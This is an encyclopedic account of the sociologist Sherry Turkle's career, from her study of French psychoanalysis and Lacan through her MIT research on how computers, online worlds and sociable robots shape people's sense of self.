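# Sherry Turkle: Career and Work

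## Harvard training and the study of French psychoanalysis, 1965 to 1978

Sherry Turkle (born 1948) is an American sociologist and licensed clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how computers affect people's sense of self and their relationships. She began interviewing computer users in the 1970s, when few households owned a computer, and was still pursuing much the same question in her 2026 book on chatbots. Her first book, however, was about the sudden French enthusiasm for psychoanalysis after 1968.

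### Degrees

Turkle entered Radcliffe College, the women's college attached to Harvard, in 1965 and earned a bachelor's degree in social studies in 1969. *Sherry Turkle*, the current profile from MIT's humanities school, lists the degree as from Radcliffe, while an older MIT page lists it as from Harvard, summa cum laude. The two descriptions are consistent because Radcliffe students took Harvard's courses. She received a joint doctorate in sociology and personality psychology from Harvard in 1976.

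Accounts of Turkle's master's degree conflict. The humanities school's profile lists an MA in sociology from the University of Chicago, while some reference entries list a Harvard master's from 1973. The evidence for Chicago is stronger. In a 2021 Fresh Air radio interview, *In 'The Empathy Diaries,' Sherry Turkle Considers The Burden Of Family Secrets*, Turkle named both the University of Chicago and Harvard as places where she had studied. The Harvard Gazette's *GSAS honors four alumni* lists only her 1969 and 1976 degrees, but this is weak evidence against a Harvard master's because the article lists no master's degree for any of the four alumni. She may have earned a second master's at Harvard on the way to her doctorate. The year of the Chicago degree is uncertain.

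Turkle's joint doctorate came out of a stay in Paris in the aftermath of May 1968, when student protests had grown into street fighting and a general strike that shook the French government for weeks. She told Fresh Air she was struck that a political event had changed how people thought about their own minds and about what they could alter in their lives and families. She wanted to study that change at Harvard, but found the psychologists of thinking on one floor and the psychologists of feeling on another. She decided to study thinking and feeling together, and took that approach in her dissertation on the May days. Sociology was then moving toward quantitative measures, but Turkle turned to long interviews, in which people could reveal both their theory of the mind and their emotional stake in it.

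### Why France came late to Freud

Psychoanalysis, which the Viennese physician Sigmund Freud developed from the 1890s, is both a theory of the mind and a treatment. According to the theory, people keep many of their wishes and memories out of consciousness, and these come back in dreams, slips of the tongue and symptoms. In treatment, the patient says whatever comes to mind, and the analyst listens for what the patient is avoiding. Freud later divided the mind into the id (the drives), the superego (an internal critic) and the ego, which has to manage the other two and the outside world.

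Freud thought his ideas were so offensive that resistance to them was a sign people had understood them. In 1914 he wrote that "the final decisive battle" would take place where resistance was greatest (Turkle, 1990), and France already seemed to be that place. The number of analysts there stayed small for decades. John Sturrock (1979), reviewing Turkle's book in the London Review of Books, notes that France had 24 officially practising analysts in 1939. The Paris Psychoanalytic Society had 11 full members when it met again in 1945, the same number as at its founding in 1926.

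Some of the doctors who did take an interest wanted to adapt Freud's ideas to French culture first. In *Fragments of an Analysis*, Macey quotes a journal founded in 1925, whose stated aim was to adapt psychoanalytic theory and technique "to the spirit of our race". He also records that the analyst Pichon proposed replacing the word "libido", which was uncomfortably close to "libidinous", with the coinage "aimance". The French objected to psychoanalysis as German before the war, and Turkle writes that it did only a little better afterwards as an American import.

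By the end of the 1960s, the situation had reversed. France had long had a psychoanalytic movement, a small body of analysts with their societies and patients. It now also had what Turkle calls a psychoanalytic culture, in which psychoanalytic ideas spread beyond the clinic into politics, schools and everyday talk. *Psychoanalytic Politics: Freud's French Revolution*, which Basic Books published in November 1978, examines how this culture developed and why it came so late.

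Turkle did her fieldwork in Paris in 1973. SuperSummary's study guide to her 2021 memoir, *The Empathy Diaries*, says she interviewed hundreds of psychoanalysts. The 1978 Kirkus review of *Psychoanalytic Politics* counts "over a hundred" interviews, including some with activists and onlookers. The lower figure is safer because it dates from the book's publication. She also attended seminars at the rival schools. By her account, being American helped because she stood outside the local quarrels, and Jacques Lacan, who was at the centre of them, gave her an interview because he was eager to reach readers in the United States.

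### Lacan and the splits

Jacques Lacan (1901–1981) was a psychiatrist and analyst who presented his work as a return to the real Freud. His *Écrits* (1966) collects papers from three decades in about nine hundred pages of notoriously difficult prose. Far more people knew him through his Paris seminar, which Sturrock describes as a glittering social occasion. Lacan's best-known claim is that the unconscious is structured like a language, so puns, slips and chance resemblances between words are part of how it normally works.

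The core of the book is a history of the French psychoanalytic societies, which Hummel (1980) retells chronologically in *The "French Freud"*. The standard session lasted fifty minutes, and in 1953 rumours spread that Lacan, then president of the Paris society, was cutting his short. (Turkle later wrote that they often lasted only five minutes.) Lacan confirmed the rumours, and two weeks later his colleagues asked for his resignation. Turkle's later account, excerpted on the London Review of Books' *Sherry Turkle* page, dates the vote of no confidence to 16 June 1953. It adds that his colleagues also objected to his theory, which was at odds with the dominant school abroad, and to his repeatedly telling them that traditional societies undermined psychoanalytic truths. The vice-president, Daniel Lagache, left with several others to found the French Society of Psychoanalysis, and Lacan joined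 them.

The new society wanted recognition from the International Psychoanalytic Association. In 1963 the association offered it on condition that Lacan and a colleague, Françoise Dolto, give up training new analysts. Members who accepted the terms formed the Psychoanalytic Association of France and won recognition. Lacan declared himself excommunicated and, in June 1964, founded the Freudian School, which also admitted people who were not analysts, including mathematicians, philosophers and literary critics.

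Lacan's own school split in 1969. He proposed a new title, "analyst of the School", for members with special theoretical ability, who would earn it through a procedure called the pass. Senior analysts would certify the candidates, and Lacan would always sit on the committee. A group around the analyst Piera Aulagnier objected to the hierarchy and left to form the Fourth Group.

Hummel describes a general problem that Turkle found beneath these quarrels. A successful analysis loosens the patient's dependence on authority. Trainee analysts are analysed by a representative of the society that will grant them their title, so if the training works, they should come out detached from that society. A psychoanalytic institution therefore either undermines itself or survives because its analyses fall short of their aim. Lacan's answer was that analysts should authorise themselves. In a 2022 passage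 that Carrigan reproduces in *When Lacan came to America*, Turkle calls this "psychoanalytic Protestantism" and compares Lacan to Luther. In her comparison, the institution sells indulgences in return for a medical degree, a residency, a training analysis and obedience to dogma.

In 1974, back in Boston and writing her thesis, Turkle wanted to train at the Boston Psychoanalytic Society and Institute. Candidates without medical degrees had to sign a waiver saying they would practise analysis only for research. According to SuperSummary, Turkle thought this was dishonest toward patients who came for help, and although she finished the coursework, she never took on patients. The older MIT page lists an affiliation with the Commonwealth of Massachusetts from 1978, presumably her state licence as a psychologist, and one with the Boston society from 1987.

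### The attack on the ego, and Turkle's explanation

Ego psychology was the dominant school abroad, especially in America. Its analysts treated the ego as an ally and tried to strengthen it so that the patient could manage in society. Rudolph Loewenstein, one of the school's founders, had been Lacan's analyst. Lacan held that the ego was an illusion and that an analyst should approach it "with daggers drawn".

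Lacan's reasoning starts from the word "I". He denied that it names a single thing in charge of a person's thoughts, although grammar makes it seem to. In his view, people acquire an identity by entering a language that existed before them, along with the laws and family names that go with it. He called this shared order the symbolic. If he is right, no natural self exists prior to society for a therapist to restore or a revolution to set free, and examining the self already means examining society. French leftists who regarded the bourgeois "individual" as a product of authority could use this idea, and Turkle argues that it even helped the French Communist Party accept psychoanalysis. SuperSummary reports that she regards her own belief that people cannot escape the language and law that form them as her most Lacanian.

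Turkle explains the French conversion to psychoanalysis by arguing that when a society changes fast, people can no longer define themselves by their old roles and turn to theories of the self. American society was changing this way in the early twentieth century, and Americans welcomed Freud's ideas. The French middle class of the same years was trying to preserve its image of France as "a self-contained, organic, interdependent, well-cemented society", and had no use for them. The German occupation and post-war strains on the family and on group loyalties weakened that image, and the upheavals of the 1960s destroyed it. In her memoir, Turkle describes such periods, when old ideas have lost their power and new ones are still taking shape, as "liminal", a term she credits to the anthropologist Victor Turner.

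The general claim might explain French interest in Freud, but not why the French took up Lacan's difficult version of him. Turkle attributes this to May 1968. In a 1990 essay she called the uprising "a festival of speech and desire", and analysts seemed to be the professionals of both. Its participants had insisted that the personal and the political could not be separated. After the uprising failed, Lacan's idea of a symbolic order, through which society is already inside every speaker, gave disappointed activists a way to turn inward. As Turkle put it in 2022, thinking of oneself as Lacanian "did not feel like giving up on the political world".

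### Lacan at MIT

If Lacan's influence depended on conditions in France, we would expect him to be received poorly abroad, and on one occasion he was. In 1975 he asked Turkle, who had just taken a post at MIT, to arrange for him to lecture there and meet American intellectuals. Denez and Volaco, who edited a Portuguese edition of his American lectures, date his talks to 24 November at Yale, 1 December at Columbia and 2 December at MIT. The full title of Turkle (2023), in *Lacan*, places his "second chance in America" in November, which fits the tour as a whole, but the MIT lecture was in December.

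SuperSummary summarizes the memoir's account of the visit. Lacan went to lunch with Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who later became Turkle's co-author, and stormed out when the restaurant staff told him to put on a tie. The linguist Noam Chomsky judged him a "charlatan". Lacan lectured on Borromean knots, sets of three rings linked so that cutting any one frees the other two, and claimed they were connected to self-reflection. The scientists were bemused and angry. The episode is a weak test of Turkle's thesis, since Lacan had brought mathematics to one of the audiences in America least likely to accept his use of it, and mathematicians in Paris might have reacted no better.

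### Objections and later editions

Reviewers liked the history better than the explanation. Kirkus Reviews praised Turkle for making Lacan accessible to Americans, but called her account of his rise "inherently plausible but empirically thin". Hummel thought this account was the weakest part of the book, a hasty application of a general theorem that tended to reduce ideas to social conditions. The criticism is fair, because two countries are a small sample and the theorem is easily adjusted to fit different cases. Defeat and occupation in the 1940s surely brought rapid change to France, yet the Paris psychoanalytic society was no larger after the war than in 1926. Turkle can answer that those years prepared France to turn to Freud later, but then the theorem cannot predict when a society will do so.

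Hummel had a more technical complaint about Turkle's chapter on the critics of psychiatry, who included the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari. Lacan distinguished the symbolic from the imaginary, the realm of images in which a person appears whole. Turkle read Deleuze and Guattari as wanting to return to the imaginary, as if it were a stage of childhood before language. Hummel replied that they rejected the distinction itself, and that Turkle had fitted them into the scheme they were trying to escape.

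Sturrock called the book "reasonable, useful and heroically neutral" and found her summary of Lacan's theory unusually good. His main criticism was that she overstated the impact of psychoanalysis. He pointed out that the psychoanalytic culture she describes was Parisian because she had done her research in Paris. He also called naive her closing suggestion that a psychoanalytic politics might prove "one of our century's most revolutionary forces". He argued that café talk about politics is a long way from political action, and he correctly predicted that no French party leader would draw policies from the *Écrits*.

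Sturrock also thought Turkle had neglected literature, a more serious objection because it changes what needs explaining. The novelist François Mauriac said in 1923 that his generation wrote under the influence of Proust and Freud. The Surrealists, led by the poet André Breton, had joined Freud to revolutionary politics decades before 1968, and Lacan had been a Surrealist in his youth. Turkle also mistakenly placed Paul Bourget, a respectable novelist, in the Surrealist circle. If French writers had absorbed Freud by the 1920s, then the resistance came mainly from doctors and professors, and in the 1960s an interest that already existed spread more widely. Sturrock expected Lacan's lasting effect to be on literary criticism. Turkle gave the Surrealists much less attention than Sturrock wanted, but she had not missed them altogether. Kirkus mentions them in its summary of her argument, and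 in 1990 she acknowledged their "early interest" and counted the link with Dalí among Lacan's credentials in May 1968.

Macey was harsher. He thought that nostalgia for May 1968 and a "curious belief" that Lacan was in some sense anti-authoritarian had spoiled Turkle's attempt to put Lacan in context. Lacan's permanent seat on the committee supports Macey's criticism, as does the dismissal of Luce Irigaray from the psychoanalysis department at Vincennes, which Macey blames on Lacan personally. But Turkle was asking why people found Lacan liberating, and a domineering teacher can have that effect. According to SuperSummary, her memoir clearly recognises that Lacan contradicted himself by telling his followers to think for themselves within the limits of his theories.

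A French translation, *La France freudienne*, appeared in 1982, and *Le Monde* ran three articles on Lacan's influence that March. Lebovici, a Paris psychiatrist with little sympathy for Lacan, summarised them in an editorial, *Jacques Lacan and French psychiatry* (1983). One contributor, Moscovici, offered the equation "Lacan + May 68 + Modernism = France". Another, Jaccard, agreed that psychoanalysis had become a new French culture. His explanation was that French secondary schools drill pupils in the close explanation of texts, which prepares them for Lacan's way of reading the unconscious. Lebovici concluded that the whole movement was a Parisian phenomenon tied to the politics of 1968, which supports Turkle's view of its cause and Sturrock's view of its extent.

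Big Think's *Sherry Turkle* lists an MIT Press paperback of the book from 1981 and a revised edition from Guilford Press in 1992. According to the *Psychoanalytic Politics* page on Sherry Turkle's website, she wrote a preface for the revised edition that sets out a theory of the conditions under which a culture takes up a set of philosophical ideas, which is the part Hummel and Kirkus had found wanting. She also added a chapter, "Dynasty 1991", on Lacan's last years, the break-up of the Freudian School and the struggles after his death. In later statements, she claimed less for Lacan than she had in the first edition. In a 1989 letter to the London Review of Books, she described her purpose as understanding what he was trying to say and "why so many people stopped to listen", and in 2022 she described how activists felt, without forecasting revolution.

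MIT Press has since reissued the second edition with another preface. Turkle's website dates the reissue to 2025, but Penguin Random House's listing, *Psychoanalytic Politics, second edition, with a new preface*, gives the publication date as 23 July 2024. According to MIT's page, *Psychoanalytic Politics*, the new preface reflects on the book's origins and on the present need to bring together thought and feeling, politics and self-examination.

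## MIT and the first studies of computer users, 1976 to 1999

Turkle arrived at MIT before she had finished her doctorate. Harry Hanham, the dean of humanities and social sciences, was setting up a program on technology and offered her a place in it. According to *Leonardo*'s review of *The Empathy Diaries*, the plan was for her to complete her dissertation and stay on as an assistant professor. But in *Wired in a conversation* (2024), published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Turkle recalled a postdoctoral post in which she was to finish her book on French psychoanalysis and think about artificial intelligence (AI). Both accounts may be right, since she already had a post when Lacan visited in late 1975, and she dates her study of computer users to 1976, shortly after she joined the faculty.

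The program was first called Technology Studies and later became Science, Technology, and Society (STS), where Turkle still holds her chair. Her early colleagues there included the economists Carl Kaysen and Michael Piore, the literary scholar Leo Marx and the psychologist Kenneth Keniston, with whom she taught a course called "Technology and the Individual". She also joined MIT's Division for Study and Research in Education, where Seymour Papert was working on how children learn to program.

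### From meaning to mechanism

Turkle told The Tech that her plans changed in her first week, when she heard people speak of "information processing errors" instead of Freudian slips. The 2005 introduction to her next book gives a fuller version, set in a class she taught while writing it. Her students had read Freud on a chairman who opened a parliamentary session by declaring it closed, which Freud took as a sign of mixed feelings about the meeting. One student, who thought of her own mind as a computer, said that a bit had dropped, perhaps because of a power surge. On this view the slip needs no motive, because a computer that stores "open" and "closed" as 1 and 0 can turn one into the other by flipping a single digit.

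People described computers in psychological terms and themselves in computing terms. Programmers said their faulty chess program felt threatened and confused value with power. A computer scientist who did not want to be interrupted at dinner said he had to "clear his buffer", and another called psychotherapy "debugging". While Turkle was trying to explain to a friend over lunch how such language spreads, a woman at the next table told her companion that the hard part was "reprogramming yourself to live alone".

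Turkle saw the work as a continuation of her Paris research, though friends thought she had changed subjects. A second theory of the mind, that it is a program, was now spreading beyond specialists, and she again set aside the question of whether the theory was true. One difference was that people could pick up this idea from a physical object, such as a toy, without reading any theory.

Many of her new colleagues doubted that there was anything to study. The usual view was that the computer was "just a tool" and people's feelings about it were irrelevant. Turkle told the media scholar Henry Jenkins, a former MIT colleague, that people at MIT tend to equate human purposes with what a technology offers. In Jenkins (2011), *Does This Technology Serve Human Purposes?*, she calls MIT the place where her ideas are "most challenged".

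### *The Second Self*

*The Second Self* (Turkle, 1984) reported on six years of fieldwork and interviews with more than four hundred people, about half of them children. The National Science Foundation funded the first three years, and the Guggenheim and Rockefeller foundations supported the later work. Turkle spent time among AI researchers, hackers (then a word for virtuoso programmers) and the first people to own computers at home. She also followed students through introductory programming courses at MIT and Harvard, and took toys and a tape recorder to children at play.

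In her work with children, Turkle adapted the method of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who began asking children in the 1920s whether clouds, dogs and rocks were alive. She asked direct questions too, but she watched what children did when nobody was questioning them. Some children who said that a computer was not alive still treated it as if it were.

One summer Turkle brought a carton of electronic games to a play group at the beach. Among them was Merlin, which plays tic-tac-toe perfectly except for occasional programmed mistakes. Robert, aged seven, tried a winning trick he had copied from a friend, but Merlin played perfectly and forced a draw. He called it a cheating machine, said "if you cheat you're alive", and threw it into the sand. Two other boys objected that Merlin did not know whether it won or lost. Jenny, aged six, settled the argument by saying that to cheat you have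 to know you are cheating.

Piaget had found that children decide what is alive largely by how it moves, such as whether it moves by itself. The children on the beach, however, were arguing about what Merlin knew. Turkle argued that a computer gives children nothing mechanical to reason about. A child who opens one finds wires and a black chip, with no gears or levers, so the nearest comparison left is with a person. She called the computer an evocative object because it provokes this kind of thinking, whatever its actual abilities.

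According to Turkle, children's interest in computers changes with age. Very young children ask what the machine is. From about seven or eight they want to master it, and in adolescence some use it to work out who they are. She found the same three concerns among adults. AI researchers asked what a mind is, hackers wanted to master ever more complicated systems, and home users enjoyed feeling like the kind of person who could do science.

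Turkle compared the computer to the Rorschach test, in which a psychologist learns about people from what they see in inkblots. Two people given the same programming task work in very different ways. One builds a small world in which everything is predictable, while the other likes a program that is always close to going out of control. She noted that, unlike someone looking at an inkblot, a programmer can keep working inside the world he or she has made and may be changed by it.

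Deborah, a thirteen-year-old in a school that had just introduced programming, shows what Turkle meant. Children there used Logo, a language Papert had helped develop, to steer a "turtle" around the screen and draw with its trail. Deborah allowed herself only one turning command, a right turn of thirty degrees, and made many designs within that rule. Away from the computer, she was struggling with overeating and the temptation to smoke, and thought of herself as bad. Working within her rule gave her another way to see herself, as someone who was in trouble because she had no rules and who could have some. Deborah said that when you program, a piece of your mind becomes "a little piece of the computer's mind". The book's title comes from this remark.

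Turkle found that computers affect people differently. Two college students in the same programming course learned that a simple program can look as if it acts on its own. Steve began to suspect that his free will was an illusion, while Paul decided that being human meant being whatever the program was not. She also worried about some users. In 1984 she was already writing that computers offered companionship "without the mutuality and complexity of a human relationship", and that some people became infatuated with control and got stuck in a private world.

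The interviews are good evidence that people could think in these ways, but weaker evidence of how many did. Turkle chose settings where people could use the computer expressively, and said that her hackers and AI researchers were not average users. She expected their relationships with machines to spread to everyone else. Some did, but the hobbyists' wish to understand every level of a computer did not, as she acknowledged twenty years later.

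Reviewers were struck by the amount of material and by Turkle's restraint. The Christian Science Monitor's *What computers are doing to people*, published in October 1984, described her aim as analytical and not alarmist. The reviewer thought the section on AI was the most stimulating, and noted that Turkle defended video games against the charge that they were mindless. In the New York Times, the psychologist Howard Gardner credited her with "a far more thorough investigation than had been carried out before". The excerpt from his review on the *Second Self* page of Turkle's website contains only praise. It ends with Gardner writing that her abundant data put her "in a favorable position" to go beyond earlier commentators, but he does not say there how far she had done so.

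### Tenure

MIT at first refused Turkle tenure, but she appealed and won. *Leonardo*'s reviewer dates her tenure to 1985. The *Christian Science Monitor* called her an associate professor in autumn 1984, which is consistent with that date because associate professors at MIT can be tenured or untenured.

The reasons for the refusal are known only from Turkle's side. She told the Financial Times in 2021 that she believed she was refused because she had challenged the status quo, and asked, "Who wants a critic?" In her memoir, she also blames sexism, and according to SuperSummary she got the dean to appeal by raising the sexist behaviour in her case. David Guy writes in his review of the memoir that she was the only woman in her department, and that a colleague told her it had been a mistake to publish *The Second Self* with Simon and Schuster, a trade publisher, instead of an academic press.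 According to Kirkus Reviews, many colleagues were also uninterested in her evidence or did not believe it.

These explanations are hard to separate, because a committee could have honest doubts about a book built on interviews and still apply them more severely to its only woman. The successful appeal suggests that something was wrong with the first decision, but it doesn't show which of her explanations is correct. Turkle stayed at MIT, although she writes in her memoir that even with tenure she "never had a sense of belonging".

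### Two ways to program

Papert was Turkle's closest intellectual partner in these years and her husband for some of them. Their best-known joint work grew out of the classroom studies in *The Second Self*. They published a first version in the feminist journal *Signs* as *Epistemological Pluralism* (1990) and a second in a journal of mathematics education as *Epistemological Pluralism and the Revaluation of the Concrete* (1992). The second title means that there is more than one valid way of knowing something, and that thinking with particular things deserves more respect than it gets.

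The paper begins with two Harvard students who were doing well in a programming course but disliked it. Lisa wrote poetry and felt her way from word to word. Robin was a pianist who learned a piece by perfecting tiny fragments and building up from them. Both wanted to program the way they wrote and played, with every part in view. Their teachers told them to plan from the top down and to use "black boxes", ready-made pieces of code whose inner workings the programmer can ignore. When Robin said she wanted to take everything apart, her teaching fellow laughed. The two women gave in and got good grades, but Robin said she had learned to "fake it", and Lisa began insisting that the computer was "just a tool".

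Turkle and Papert call the approved style planning. A planner divides a problem into parts, solves each one separately and combines the solutions. They call the other style bricolage, a term from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who used it for a kind of tinkering with familiar materials. A bricoleur starts with something small that works, looks at it, changes it and looks again, much as a painter steps back between brushstrokes.

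Their best example is Anne, a fourth-grader who liked to paint. She was programming a flock of birds to fly across the screen, vanish and reappear. Each bird was a "sprite", a Logo object that keeps moving once it has a speed and a direction. The program would have been easy to write if all the birds had been red, because one command could set their colour to invisible and another could set it back to red. But Anne wanted birds of different colours, so the program had to restore each bird's original colour.

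A planner would solve this with variables:

1. Store each bird's colour under a name.
2. Set every bird's colour to invisible.
3. When the birds are due back, look up each stored colour and restore it.

Anne knew how to do this but preferred to cover the bird up, as a painter covers a mistake. She made a second sprite the colour of the sky and placed it over the bird whenever she wanted the bird to disappear. The bird never changed colour, so the program did not have to store its colour. Her classmates had also combined sprites, but only side by side, to make bigger pictures. Anne stacked them to make a new kind of object, a bird with a screen, that could do something neither sprite could do alone. She built the program through small changes, starting from a single black bird, so it worked at every stage.

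Turkle and Papert use Anne's program to argue that bricolage is not an immature form of planning. Piaget held that children progress from thinking with concrete things to thinking with abstract rules, which would make Anne's approach something to outgrow. Turkle and Papert reply that "formal reasoning is not a stage, but a style". They had interviewed highly skilled graduate students in computer science who worked as bricoleurs, and saw much of the same style among hackers. They also draw on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had criticized a theory of moral development for ranking reasoning from universal principles above reasoning about the particular people involved. Turkle and Papert argue that if both styles can produce good work, a course that permits only one wastes talent and drives people away. Of 37 women they surveyed in a local computer society, 17 had changed their style to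 suit the fashion.

Women were more likely to be among those driven away. Turkle and Papert sorted their case studies by style and sex:

| Group | Women or girls preferring bricolage and closeness to objects | Men or boys preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| College students | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

These numbers are small, and chance could account for the difference among the college students. The people who proposed the theory also sorted the cases. The contrast was sharpest in a wealthy private school in the South, where Turkle and Papert thought girls and boys had the most traditional upbringing, so at least part of the difference is probably learned. They put little weight on the statistics and cared more about why schools and employers recognised only one style.

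The argument is stronger for learning to program than for programming in general. Anne's screen hides a bird only while the sky behind it is one colour, while the planner's variables would work against any background. Planning also lets many people work on parts of a large program without understanding the rest, an advantage that Turkle and Papert acknowledge. But they were asking about "even the most basic elements of computation", and a beginner's course need not divide work as a software company does. They also thought the industry was moving toward their view, since the Apple Macintosh had replaced typed commands with icons that users could move around the screen.

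### *Life on the Screen*

The Macintosh was the starting point for Turkle's next book, *Life on the Screen: Identity in the Age of the Internet*, which Simon and Schuster published in 1995. She had written *The Second Self* on an Apple II with its circuits exposed, typing a command even to put a heading in bold. Early owners called such machines transparent because they could see how they worked. Macintosh users also called their machines transparent, but meant that they could use them right away without knowing how they worked. Turkle described the change as learning to take the computer "at (inter)face value".

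Her example was Tim, a thirteen-year-old who played SimLife, a game in which the player designs creatures and their environment. He played well without knowing its rules. He assumed he would not understand the whole game any time soon, and told her, "So I just play it." A decade earlier, by contrast, Deborah had made her own rule and knew exactly what followed from it.

Turkle returned to this comparison when MIT Press reissued *The Second Self* in 2005, with a new introduction and epilogue and only minor changes to the original text. By then she thought that teachers who wanted children to understand computers had largely lost. Players of SimCity, a game about running a town, often got the impression that higher taxes cause riots. A programmer could just as easily have made higher taxes improve health and productivity, but a child who has never written a program may not realise that somebody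 chose the rule. Rouleau, reviewing the new edition, agreed that people now used computers without thinking about how they worked.

The best-known part of *Life on the Screen* is about MUDs, text-based virtual worlds where many players at once type what their invented characters say and do, and everyone else in the same "room" reads it. Turkle joined MUDs herself and interviewed players face to face. One player, a college student she calls Doug, played four characters in three MUDs, among them a seductive woman, a macho cowboy type and a rabbit called Carrot. He kept several windows open on his screen and moved between them. He told her that real life was "just one more window", and not usually his best one.

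Turkle connected this with Lacan's view of the ego as an illusion, which she had found hard to apply to her own life. People could try out the idea in a MUD. She thought the different sides of a healthy person were connected, and she admired a flexible self that could move among them and stay in touch with them all. She distinguished the players from patients with multiple personality disorder, whose parts are cut off from one another.

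For some players this was close to therapy. One young woman had lost a leg in a car accident and, while recovering, created a character who had also lost one. Other players got to know the character, who began a romance in which both partners acknowledged the missing limb. The woman told Turkle that this had helped her accept her own body and begin relationships again outside the game. Turkle described such cases as "working through", a psychoanalytic term for returning to a problem and reaching a new resolution.

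Other players only repeated their problems, which analysts call "acting out". A lonely physics student built a charming, popular character and held a virtual wedding, but felt worse about himself afterward because the success belonged to the character. Turkle also worried that people might neglect the places where they lived in favor of online communities, and that a vivid simulation could make ordinary experience seem dull.

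Doug and the woman with the prosthesis show that people could use a MUD to explore a self, but Turkle was most likely to be interested in players who created several characters. The sociologist Lori Kendall, who did fieldwork in a MUD in the 1990s, found regulars who kept fairly stable identities and still judged one another by what they knew of life offline. MUD players were also few, and many were students with free university accounts and spare time. Turkle's account fits some of them well but is less convincing as a description of how the internet affected identity in general.

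In 1995 Turkle was hopeful about life online, with conditions. Near the end of the book she wrote that "virtuality need not be a prison" and compared it to a raft or a ladder that people could leave behind once it had taken them somewhere better. She expected them to apply what they learned online to the rest of their lives.

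## The Initiative on Technology and Self, robots and phones, 2000 to 2021

While Turkle was finishing *Life on the Screen*, engineers and toy makers were starting to build machines designed to elicit affection. She began fieldwork on them in 1997, the year American children took up the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a small screen in a plastic egg. In her contribution to Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), she called such machines relational artifacts, meaning objects that respond to people's feelings and present themselves as having feelings of their own.

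In 2001 Turkle founded the MIT Initiative on Technology and Self, a research centre on how people's relationships with things help form their identities. It studied robots, psychiatric drugs, video games and simulation software. Turkle had noticed that people she asked about computers often answered by talking about medication. In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?* (2004), she argued that someone who has taken Prozac and come to see the mind as a biochemical machine is only a small step from seeing it as a computer.

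The National Science Foundation gave MIT $148,714 for work on relational artifacts between September 2001 and August 2003. The NSF (2001) abstract does not name the investigator, but the grant was Turkle's. She lists it under her own name, as SES-0115668, in the acknowledgements of *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), where she also thanks the Mitchell Kapor Foundation and Intel.

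### Evocative objects

At the Initiative, Turkle extended the term "evocative object" from computers to things in general. She wanted to know how devices affect people, whereas designers usually describe what devices help people do. The designer of a Palm Pilot, a pocket organiser of the time, would say that it helped people manage complicated lives, but one owner told Turkle that when hers crashed, "it was like a death".

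Psychoanalysts had a theory of "object relations", but the objects in it were mostly people. One exception was what the British analyst D. W. Winnicott called the transitional object, such as a blanket or teddy bear, which infants experience as partly themselves and partly something else. Turkle thought adults had similar experiences with computers, and wanted a theory of object relations about actual objects.

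The Initiative held an Evocative Objects symposium at MIT on 5 March 2004. The programme in *This Friday Evocative Objects Symposium* (Chan, 2004) listed talks by the composer Tod Machover on his cello, Anne Pollock on living with an implanted defibrillator, and the archaeologist David Mitten on a stone axehead from around 3400 B.C. Guests were to bring their favourite real and fake objects to lunch.

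Essays by all three speakers appeared in collections that Turkle edited for MIT Press. *Evocative Objects* (2007) contains short memoirs, each about one object. *Falling for Science* (2008) collects essays by scientists and MIT students on the childhood objects that drew them to science. *The Inner History of Devices* (2008) combines memoir, clinical cases and fieldwork. In *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009), Turkle reported that scientists, engineers and architects could do things with simulations that were otherwise impossible. Some also feared that their students trusted the screen too much and were losing touch with the physical things it represented.

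### Children and robots

Turkle counts ELIZA as an early relational artifact. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' typed statements back into questions. He was disturbed when his students confided in it and asked to be alone with it. Turkle, who was teaching with him in 1976, thought ELIZA was no more threatening than an interactive diary, since users could see how simple it was and chose to play along. By 2007 she suspected that she had underestimated the students' attachment to it, and that some had simply been happy to talk to a machine.

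The new toys gave people more reason to get attached. A Tamagotchi needed food, cleaning and amusement, and without them it died or, in the American version, went back to its home planet. Turkle concluded that people come to love what they nurture. A doll is passive, so a child who has broken her mother's china can work through her guilt by putting her Barbie in detention. When a robot cries or asks for a hug, its behavior determines what the play is about. Turkle described this as a move from projection to engagement, or "from Rorschach to relationship".

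Turkle gave 30 elementary school children Furbies to take home. A Furby is a furry toy with large eyes that is programmed to switch gradually from speaking "Furbish" to simple English phrases, but most of the children were convinced that they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Katherine, aged five, thought hers was more alive than a Tamagotchi because "it likes to sleep with me". The Furby owners talked about how they felt toward the toy and how it might feel toward them, whereas the children on the beach in the 1980s had argued about what a game knew.

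The largest of the children's studies took place in the summer of 2001 at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Sixty children met Kismet, a robotic head with paper ears and false eyelashes that made eye contact and babbled, or Cog, a humanoid torso that copied arm movements. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle and colleagues, reports that each child had about twenty minutes of individual time with a robot, talked to a researcher about it, and then came back for half an hour in a group. The children were aged 5 to 13, as Turkle's 2007 article states. The paper's abstract gives the ages as 8 to 13, but its text describes a girl of five and another of seven. Two of the co-authors, Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, had built the robots.

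The robots often failed, and one of Cog's arms was broken all summer. Most children kept trying and made excuses for the robots. Marianne, aged ten, asked Kismet "How are you doing?" again and again, more gently each time. When it finally made an unintelligible noise, she apologised for not hearing it.

Scassellati then tried to demystify Cog for the children. He explained how it tracked movement, showed them its instructions scrolling down a screen, and let them drive it themselves. Within minutes they were competing for its attention again. Turkle compares this to looking at a scan of someone's brain, which does not stop us from treating that person as a person. But we are right to keep treating them that way, so the comparison does not show that the children were mistaken. They may have held a false belief about Cog, or they may have understood the explanation and gone back to a game they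 enjoyed. The team called the work exploratory, and the sessions could not show which was true. Turkle later said that she ran a parallel study with dolls whenever she studied a robot, and that "everything is different with a doll".

### Robots in nursing homes

Turkle also took robots to older people in their own homes and in Massachusetts nursing homes. Turkle, Taggart and colleagues (2006) published cases in *Relational artifacts with children and elders*, and Turkle summarised several of them the next year. Ruth, aged 72, was depressed because her son had broken off contact. She had a Paro, a Japanese robot seal that responds to stroking and turns toward voices. Ruth decided that it was sad too, and told it, "It's tough out there." Turkle inferred that Ruth was comforting herself by comforting the robot.

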